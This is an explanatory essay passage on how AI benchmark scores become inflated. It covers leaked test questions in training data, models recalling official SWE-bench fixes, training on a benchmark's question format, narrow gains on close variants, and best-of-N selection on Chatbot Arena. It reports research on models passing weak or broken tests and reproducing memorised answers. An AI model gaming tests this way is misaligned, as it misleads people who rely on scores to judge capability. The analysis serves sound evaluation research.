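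Even replication can be measured in different ways, with different results. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers and judged the results by 13 criteria, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most generous criterion combined the new data with the original data, so the original positive result counted towards success. The strictest required the original effect to fall within the range of values compatible with the new data. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) likewise concludes that there is no single answer to what it means for a result to replicate. A study that compares citations with replication could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which criterion it uses.

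The type of citation may matter too. *Visualization toolkits for enriching meta-analyses through evidence maps* reports that cancer biology studies that replicated fully had more citations in policy documents and patents than those that did not. It offers this as an illustration, without a formal test, but the pattern is plausible because officials and inventors have a practical reason to care whether a finding is true, and scientists are rarely promoted for being cited in a patent.

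If prize committees and expert panels relied on citation counts, their judgments would stay highly correlated with citations even if both drifted away from quality. Replications are less vulnerable to this problem because a paper's citations cannot change the result of a new experiment. Tyner and colleagues found no significant change in replication success between papers published in 2009 and those published in 2018. That is some evidence against a steady decline in the reliability of this kind of research, although scientists were already under strong pressure to publish in prominent journals by 2009.

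## Test questions that end up in training data

Researchers usually publish AI benchmarks in full so that anyone can run them, and developers train their models largely on text from the public web. Test questions can therefore end up in the training data by accident, whereas the contractors in Texarkana taught pupils the test answers on purpose.

### How the questions get in

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched about 46 terabytes of text for questions from 24 benchmarks. The text came from web crawls, which are bulk copies of public web pages, and from two collections prepared for training models. The researchers cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared somewhere in the text. In one of the training collections, 27.7% of the MMLU questions they checked and 32.6% of those from ARC-Challenge,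 a science test, were dirty. In that collection, 82.6% of all dirty questions appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format.

Test questions reach the web in several ways. Some benchmarks take their questions from public sites, for example by reusing mathematics competition problems. People also copy a benchmark's questions into online quizzes or other benchmarks, and quote them as examples in papers and blog posts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, adds that developers can introduce test questions into training data themselves, through public datasets that contain them or practice material that an AI model has generated from benchmark problems.

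Questions from new benchmarks are absent from text collections at first and then begin to appear in them. None of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, appeared in the older collections, but three appeared in a crawl from January 2025. The trend is uneven. That crawl contained 5.5% of the questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, while the next one contained 0.8%.

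These figures describe the text available for training. Developers filter that text, so a test question found in it may never reach a model. For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passages and not the questions about them, so their highest rate, 40.1% for the reading test SQuAD, does not show how many of its questions were available.

### What a model learns from repeated copies

Training adjusts a model to better predict its training text. The more often a question appears there with its answer, the more strongly the model tends to give that answer. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues measured this effect in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) by training small models from scratch. They inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data up to 144 times each and kept 10,000 similar questions out. The table shows the accuracy of their smallest and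 largest models, as measured by the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Model size | Questions never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

The larger model gained more from a few copies of a test question. But these models were trained on only about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and many modern models are trained on far more. Training on fresh text reduces the effect of the copies. When Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model on 15 times as much text, 12 copies no longer made a measurable difference. In a model with 7 billion parameters, four copies raised accuracy by 17 points, but a fairly short period of further training removed 87% of that gain.

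The forgetting isn't always complete. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the effect of 144 copies was still detectable after long further training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), five copies of a test set left no consistent advantage at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Fine-tuning, a later stage on fewer, more specialised examples, then brought back an advantage of up to 4%, which a developer who checked for inflated scores only before fine-tuning would have missed.

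Models seem to need more copies of the test questions in their training data when they have to write out a solution instead of choosing from a list. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, added copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, to the training data of small models. Up to 10 copies had little effect, but at around 100 the scores jumped to near the maximum. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics from them. Larger models might learn more, since these had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without the added copies.

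Copies of test questions are especially effective at raising scores when they appear late in training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. On two of the six, it also beat a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

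### Copies that filters miss

Developers usually remove contamination by searching for runs of words that a training document shares with a benchmark. Suppose a test question begins "A farmer has 17 sheep and sells 9 of them at the market on Monday", and a web page has "On Monday, nine of a farmer's seventeen sheep went to market". The page describes the same problem but shares no long run of words with the question. *K2-Horizon* describes a search for shared runs of eight tokens across 208 benchmarks, and states that it will not find paraphrased or translated questions. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents training data in 36 languages, also notes that translated questions can pass through such filters and still raise scores.

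The low match rates that developers report can also be misleading, because a benchmark is tiny compared with the training data. The highest rate in *K2-Horizon* was 0.026% of documents. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) searched for passages similar in meaning to benchmark questions and used an AI model to check each match. It removed only about 0.09% of the data for the later stages of training, but the removed data matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

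Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded copies of test problems in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data. They counted as a copy any training example that would teach a model how to solve the test problem, however different the wording. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one copy, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No single published filter they applied removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed copies.

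This definition of contamination is broad. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise in introductory programming courses. A huge collection of code is bound to contain an equivalent, and learning from it seems closer to how students learn programming than to cheating.

Reworded copies can still have a large effect. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples were copies of this kind. When they fine-tuned models on data with that proportion of reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, scores rose by 10 to 11 points even on MuSR questions that had no copies in the data. The researchers had found no reworded MuSR questions in Olmo 3's data and generated their own, so the experiment shows only what contamination at a realistic rate could do.

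### Accident or intent

Spiesberger and colleagues also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for a late stage of Olmo 3's training. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error. The error was probably accidental, since a team trying to cheat would be unlikely to publish the evidence.

A high score looks the same whether the leak was accidental or deliberate, so the location of the copies is a better clue. Copies scattered across ordinary web pages suggest an accident. Copies in the fine-tuning data are more suspicious if they match the test's exact format and are repeated many times, as is a dataset containing only the benchmarks the company advertised. But ZebraLogic is a reason not to rely on location alone. The best evidence would be internal records of who added the data and whether anyone switched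 off a filter or ignored a warning. Most developers publish neither their data nor such records.

Accidental leaks of test questions into training data would raise scores even if nobody cared about the scores, so contamination alone is not evidence for Campbell's law. Pressure to score well can still make these leaks more common by leading developers to neglect filtering. A developer who thoroughly filters out test questions gets a lower score than a rival who doesn't, and has to explain the difference to customers.

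### How memorised answers change a score

Suppose a model has memorised a share x of a benchmark's questions and always gets them right. If its true accuracy is p, its score is

x + (1 − x)p

With p = 0.60 and x = 0.20, the score is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68. Memorisation adds x(1 − p), or 8 percentage points. The same amount of memorisation adds only 1 point for a model with a true accuracy of 0.95, which would have solved most of the memorised questions anyway.

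Whether memorisation changes the ranking depends on how many answers each model has memorised. A rival with a true accuracy of 0.65 and no memorised answers scores 0.65 and ranks below the weaker model, which scores 0.68. If both have memorised 20% of the questions, the rival scores 0.72 and ranks higher, but its lead is 4 points instead of the 5 points between their true accuracies.

The formula assumes that memorised questions are as hard as the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have copies in the training data. If a model has mostly memorised questions that it could solve anyway, the inflation is smaller than the formula gives.

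### Ways to detect contamination

Searching the training data is the most direct way to find test questions in it, but outsiders can rarely do this, and a search misses many reworded copies. If the data are secret, testers can give a model part of a question and ask it to supply the rest, or ask for the official answer word for word. A model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage has almost certainly seen the text. The test does not show how much the text raised the model's score, and a model that fails to recite a passage may still have learned the answer from it.

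Testers can also compare scores on questions from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date of the newest text in its training data. A model cannot have memorised questions that did not yet exist. But the newer questions may be harder. A matched test addresses this with new questions written to be as difficult as the old ones. These questions are expensive to write, and the test works only as long as they stay out of the training data.

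### A new version of a school mathematics test

The best-known matched test is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write new problems in the style of GSM8K and kept 1,205 that matched the original in the number of steps and the size of the answers. Other people trying to pick out the one new problem in a set of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test was if anything slightly easier.

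The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, as did the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families to a lesser extent. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also scored substantially lower. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

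A model whose score dropped could still be capable of mathematics. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. If its true accuracy was about 50%, the formula implies that it had memorised roughly 12% of the old ones.

Leading developers may have filtered their data better, or their models may have been good enough to solve the problems without the leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large, the strongest Mistral model they tested, was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula also supports this explanation, since a model that can solve 95% of the problems gains almost nothing from memorising some of them. For the same reason, a matched test of easy questions can't show whether a strong model's training data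 were clean.

Memorisation explained only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to drop further, but one of the models with the largest drops assigned it a fairly low probability. The Llemma models showed hardly any drop, even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had trained on similar problems, or had released whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

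### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a project's code and an issue (a report of a problem) and has to fix the code. Evaluators then run tests that the model has not seen. Some fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that nothing else has broken.

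According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers vetted the tasks, with three reviewing each one. Epoch, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, had estimated that 5–10% of the tasks still contained errors. When Epoch tests a model, it deletes the part of the project's history that comes after the issue, so that the model can't look up the human fix.

The fixes for SWE-Bench issues can't be removed from the web, and some models seem to remember them. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the description of an issue and asked which file contained the fault. The best model named the correct file 76% of the time. This suggests memorisation but doesn't prove it, because an experienced user of these projects could also guess many of the files.

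By early 2026 the best score was rising more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

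That percentage is a share of the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because models often failed them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Some of the 362 unaudited tasks may also have flaws.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One task's tests required a new function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

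Flawed tests of this kind reject correct work, which lowers scores. Leaked answers raise scores most on these same tasks, because a model that has memorized the official fix can reproduce the arbitrary details that the tests require. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a parameter called "edit_only" and the version of the software that had introduced it. The tests required that parameter, but the issue did not specify it.

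Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the top score had gained in six months. Memorization may not have caused that gain, since earlier models could have passed many of them too. But when the best models are only a few points apart, memorizing a few dozen fixes is enough to change their ranking.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task, with up to 15 rounds of prompts for each. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of official fixes. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID number. GPT-5 had access to the fixes and could have revealed them in its prompts, so OpenAI had another model check for this. The company published examples but no count of how many tasks each model had memorized.

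OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected real improvements in software development, and stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's examples show that leading models had been trained on some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

### The same tasks in disguise

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring the inflation. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it without changing what it did. For example, the class "QuerySet" could become "LedgerSuite". They kept the faults and the tests the same.

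| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop can't be compared with the others'. The two GPT models swapped ranks, but their scores were so close that chance could explain the swap.

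Most of the drop came from the new names, which alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issues lowered them by at most 2. The models also had to search for much longer. On one task, a model took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

If the disguised scores represent true accuracy, the formula implies that GPT 5.1 had memorised about 13% of the tasks, GPT-5.4-mini 17% and DeepSeek 18%. DeepSeek lost the fewest points but has the highest implied share because it could solve most of the tasks without having memorised them. Chen and colleagues also showed the models each issue piece by piece and had experts look for details that the models could not have got from the prompt. Each model recalled something specific about more than 65% of the tasks, and parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18%. The 18% figure is close to the shares implied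 by the drops in score, though this could be a coincidence.

The disguise may exaggerate the inflation by making the tasks harder. Meaningful names help anyone who reads code, and a name like "LedgerSuite" is misleading in a program that has nothing to do with ledgers. To check for this, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise didn't make the tasks harder, but the evidence is weak because a drop proportional to the one on the older tasks would have been only four or five tasks.

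The new tasks also illustrate the problem with comparing scores by date. GPT-5.4-mini scored almost 30 points lower on them than on SWE-bench Verified, but disguising the older tasks lowered its score on them by only 11 points. Most of the gap is therefore probably due to the new tasks being harder rather than to contamination.

Some of the knowledge the disguise removed was useful. A model that knows Django, a popular web framework in the benchmark, will help a programmer who uses Django. It will be less helpful to a company whose private code it has never seen, so the disguised score is probably the better guide for that company.

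### SWE-bench Pro

In its February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but it was rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Doubts about the grading emerged in May 2026. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve ran ten model configurations on 30 randomly chosen tasks and had an AI model judge the results. The benchmark's tests had rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model that solved every task would score 76%, below the best model's 80.3%. However, 30 tasks is a small sample, and Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark.

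OpenAI's own audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (dated 8 July 2026 by The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*), also found many broken tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed them and judged 200 broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, whereas the earlier audit's 59.4% did not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

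The flaws both lower and raise scores. Many tests were too strict or required things the instructions left out, but others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken ones scores 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed what the strict ones required or remembered the official fixes, and OpenAI's audit does not separate these explanations. The broken tests alone cannot explain the 57-point rise, because they were just as broken eight months earlier. The models became either much better at fixing software or better at anticipating what the tests would check.

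## Training for the type of question a benchmark asks

A developer can raise a benchmark score without training on any of the benchmark's questions, because practice on other questions of the same kind may be enough. If a benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, the developer can remove them all from the training data and add 100,000 different multiple-choice questions. The model then gets better at comparing four options and replying with a letter. Filters for leaked questions look for copies and paraphrases, so they don't remove this material.

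Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". *Task Contamination* (2023) had raised a similar worry, that a model may already have trained on examples of a supposedly new task. Dominguez-Olmedo et al. consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics were held in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, and runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers let everyone train that way, and athletes came to see it as an excellent method.

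Such practice can teach a real skill. A model that has worked through thousands of programming exercises may well write better programs for its users. In the earlier equation, S = C + G, skill at a format counts as capability (C) for people who need it and as part of everything else (G) for people who don't. Practice in a terminal helps a company that wants an AI agent to type commands into one. A doctor who asks a model about a drug gains little from its skill at the multiple-choice format.

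### Fifty-six models with the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, which are trained on general text but not yet turned into chatbots. They split the models into older and newer groups at November 2023, because around then developers began reporting practices that might amount to training on the test task. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

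The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, whose lead shrank by more than nine tenths, to 0.5 points on each benchmark.

The researchers changed the format of the questions to find out what the newer models were better at. Two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the prompt doesn't list the possible answers. Testers instead check which answer the model rates as most likely to follow the question. The table shows the newer models' average lead, in percentage points, in each format.

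| Benchmark | Cloze format | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after the same extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

The newer models led when the questions were multiple choice but had almost no lead on the same questions in the other format. If they had known more facts, they should have led in both formats. Memorised test questions are also unlikely to explain the lead, because ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag did not normally appear as multiple choice.

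Other work supports the idea that knowing a fact and answering in a particular format are partly separate skills. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when, during training, a model became able to produce facts in several formats. Once a fact had emerged in other formats, the model could also produce it in multiple-choice questions by the expected point 72% of the time, but in sentence completion only 32%. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites an experiment in which reordering the answer options lowered accuracy on MMLU by up to 13%.

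The evidence for GSM8K is weaker because working through 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the style of the test. The newer models could have been better at mathematics until the older ones caught up by learning the same skills from these problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had no equivalent of the cloze test to rule this out.

The newer models may also have improved less because they were harder to train further. Developers had begun to train models on much more text for their size, and *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) argues that this makes later fine-tuning less effective. But that could not explain why the newer models' lead depended on the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the older models, which then scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models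 without that training. After both groups received further training, each lead shrank to 0.6 points.

Unequal preparation had distorted rankings as well as scores. Before the extra training, the Qwen 1.5 models looked better than the Llama 2 models, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, none of the three families was clearly better than the others at the same amount of computation. Models that used more computation still scored higher, so this doesn't mean that AI had stopped improving. But at a given amount of computation, the apparent progress since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

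### Rankings after equal preparation

If uneven training for benchmarks distorts rankings, the rankings from different benchmarks should agree better once every model has been trained for each benchmark. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026, first posted in 2025) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* by fine-tuning 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and comparing the resulting rankings.

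The average agreement between two benchmarks, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put 88% of pairs of models in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

Benchmark rankings can agree with one another and still be wrong, so the researchers also ranked the models by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after the models' release. The agreement between this ranking and the benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.74 after fine-tuning. For base models, the text-prediction ranking before fine-tuning had an agreement of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after it. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have revealed differences that already existed, at least among base models.

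The largest of the 61 models had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Large models usually beat small ones, so agreement is easier to achieve here than it would be among a few leading models of similar ability. The method is also hard to apply to those leading models, because some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune them easily. A public leaderboard called LM-Harmony now ranks models this way for people who plan to fine-tune one on their own data. An ordinary score may still be more useful to someone who wants to use a model without fine-tuning it.

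The choice of practice material can also change a model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16% depending on the collection. They proposed a method that needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question, then on the benchmark's other questions without their answers, and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often.

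Wang and Heckel applied this method to a mathematics model and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions had led the original by an average of 27 points, but the lead almost disappeared once all the models had been trained for the benchmark's type of question. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers and kept its lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. Alternatively, the extra training may have taught the original model much of what the fine-tuned versions had already learned, in which case the earlier gains were real but easy to reproduce.

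Equal preparation might also reduce the incentive to train for a benchmark. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) models a contest between developers who can spend money on raising their scores. Under ordinary testing, the contest has no Nash equilibrium, so whatever the developers plan, at least one could gain by changing only its own plan. If the organiser gives every model the same preparation, the contest has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. The analysis treats that quality as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that practising for a benchmark improves a model in useful ways.

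### Training data and environments that resemble benchmarks

Developers have documented several ways of training for a type of task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo teams added examples of instructions and answers to the first stage of training. The StableLM 2 team rewrote some of its training data to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their mixtures of training data partly by benchmark performance, which can favour benchmark-like text even if nobody adds it deliberately.

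*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method. The researchers measure how similar a sample of documents is to examples from chosen benchmarks. They use these measurements to train a program that estimates the similarity of every other document, then keep the documents it rates most similar. A web page explaining how to solve a type of physics problem could rank highly without containing any test question.

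AI agents, which take a series of actions on a computer, can practise in training environments that provide a workspace, a task and software to check the result. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) presents 1,535 training tasks for agents that work in a terminal. It compares them with 3,251 test items, including those of Terminal-Bench, a popular benchmark for the same kind of work, to find identical text, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meanings. These checks are a sensible precaution against leaks, but they would not catch a new task that exercises the same skills in the same kind of workspace.

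These reports describe what developers did, but they don't show that the resulting gains were narrow. An agent that has practised 1,535 terminal tasks might be better at terminal work in general. Testing this requires tasks that differ from the benchmark.

### Lower scores on close variants

The clearest case of a narrow gain comes from speech recognition. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models, mainly on VoxPopuli, a benchmark of speeches in the European Parliament. Its official transcripts contain errors in roughly 3% of words. For example, a speaker may say "Thank you Mr President" where the transcript has only "Mr President". The highest-scoring models often reproduced such errors, which raised their scores but made their transcripts less accurate. When the researchers silenced a spoken number in the recording,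 some models still supplied the correct one.

The models could often recognize the words, because they transcribed them correctly when the researchers played only a short clip. The errors persisted with artificial copies of the test speakers' voices but often weakened with new speakers from June 2026. None of this proves that anyone meant to game the benchmark. In a widely used version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training recordings, so a developer who used those recordings as intended could have accidentally trained a model to make these errors.

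Evidence from programming is similar but less conclusive. DeepSWE, the benchmark that Datacurve was promoting when it criticised SWE-bench Pro, has 113 tasks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's authors wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public projects, which limits leaks. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo created a variant, MaxxBench, by making small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks, such as requiring lowercase file names.

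*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated their comparison with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%, so Kimi remained ahead. The drops are consistent with narrow training, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Leaked material could also explain the drops, since Kimi's output included hidden requirements from Terminal-Bench that its instructions had never mentioned.

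The same pattern appears in robotics. In CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot arm attempts chains of five tasks, the standard test always starts with the blocks in the same positions. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) moved them to other positions within the range used in training. On average, RoboFlamingo then completed half a task less per chain, GR-1 three quarters of a task less and X-VLA about one task less, so the more recent systems lost more. Developers might have caused this without any special training, by keeping whichever version did best on the standard positions.

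A score can also fall because the original test was too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) kept the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified but made the tests stricter for 251 of them. The five leading agents lost an average of 14.56 points, and all of the top 30 changed rank. Those agents had benefited from tests that accepted faulty fixes, which is a different problem from having practised the task.

Many accusations of "benchmaxxing", the popular name for tuning a model to benchmarks, rest on even less evidence. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, doubted published scores that put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 at programming, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. He complained that companies reveal little about the tools, prompts and settings behind their scores. That is a good reason not to compare the scores directly, but a surprising ranking does not show that Meta trained for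 the benchmark.

### A test for narrow and general gains

A better way to check such a suspicion is to compare a model's gain on the benchmark with its gain on tasks that need the same skill in a different format. A third test, with the same format but a different subject, helps identify the cause. The table gives invented results for three models after further training, where the benchmark is a multiple-choice biology test.

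| Invented example | Biology, multiple choice (the benchmark) | Biology, written answers | History, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +12 points | +9 points | +1 point |
| Model B | +12 points | +2 points | +8 points |
| Model C | +12 points | +2 points | +1 point |

Model A has probably learned biology. Model B has mostly learned to answer multiple-choice questions, since it also improved in history. Model C improved only on the benchmark, which suggests that it saw leaked questions or was trained on that test's peculiarities.

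A point on one test may be harder to earn than a point on the other, so the gains have to be put on a common scale. Suppose earlier models without special preparation typically gained 0.8 points on the written test for every point on the benchmark. A general gain of 12 points on the benchmark should then bring about 9.6 points on the written test. Model A gained 9 points, or 94% of that, and Model B gained 2, or 21%. By this estimate, about 2.5 of Model B's 12 benchmark points reflect general improvement in biology, and the other 9.5 are narrow gains.

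The tests also have to be large. If each written score comes from a separate set of 500 questions, the margin of error on a gain is about 6 points either way, which is too wide to tell Model A from Model B reliably. With 5,000 questions, the margin falls to about 2 points. Using the same questions before and after training would narrow it further, provided they stay out of the training data.

The newer models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study resemble Model B. They led on MMLU by 6.8 points in the multiple-choice format but by 0.8 in the cloze format, and they also led on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag once those benchmarks were reformatted as multiple choice. A comparable test for programming agents could use bugs in private code, with different tools and a different way of describing the problem. An agent that had become better at fixing software should keep most of its gain on that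 test.

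## Testing many versions and publishing the best

A developer can get a higher score without special training by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. This practice, called best-of-N selection, works on any test whose scores involve some luck. Most evidence about it comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by visitors' votes on pairs of answers.

### How votes become scores

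The site could simply count each model's wins, but that would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. It uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. The method gives every AI model a score and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the gap between two scores. If R_A and R_B are the scores of models A and B, then

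P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Software finds the scores that best fit all the votes. Two models with equal scores should each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time. The scores also let the site compare models that were never paired in a vote. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of the time.

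A score based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that after n votes against evenly matched opponents, the error from luck has a standard deviation of about 347 / √n points. That is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, and halving it takes four times as many votes.

### Luck and real improvement

Suppose a laboratory submits N identical copies of a model. They all have the same true score, but luck pushes some measured scores up and others down. If σ is the standard deviation of the luck and Φ(x) is the chance that a single score is less than x standard deviations above the truth, the chance that all N scores are below that point is Φ(x)^N. With ten copies, this chance is one half when x is 1.5, so the best score is as likely as not to be at least 1.5σ too high. Averaging over all possible results gives

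expected excess of the best score = σ × ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the bell curve. For ten copies the answer is 1.54σ. The excess grows slowly after that, reaching 2.00σ for 27 copies and 2.25σ for 50. Singh and colleagues use a simpler approximation, σ√(2 ln N), which is too high for small numbers of versions. It gives 2.15σ for ten.

In practice, versions of a model differ in quality, so the best score also reflects some real improvement. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, their measured scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²). The best of ten then scores 1.54 of these standard deviations above the average version, and a fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²) of this advantage is real, as in the earlier model of capability plus everything else. The table assumes 3,000 votes for each version, and its last two columns set τ to 20 points, an illustrative value from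 Singh and colleagues.

| Versions tested | Luck, identical versions | Luck, differing versions | Real gain, differing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 points | 1.1 points | 10.8 points |
| 10 | 9.8 points | 2.9 points | 29.3 points |
| 27 | 12.7 points | 3.8 points | 38.1 points |
| 50 | 14.3 points | 4.3 points | 42.9 points |

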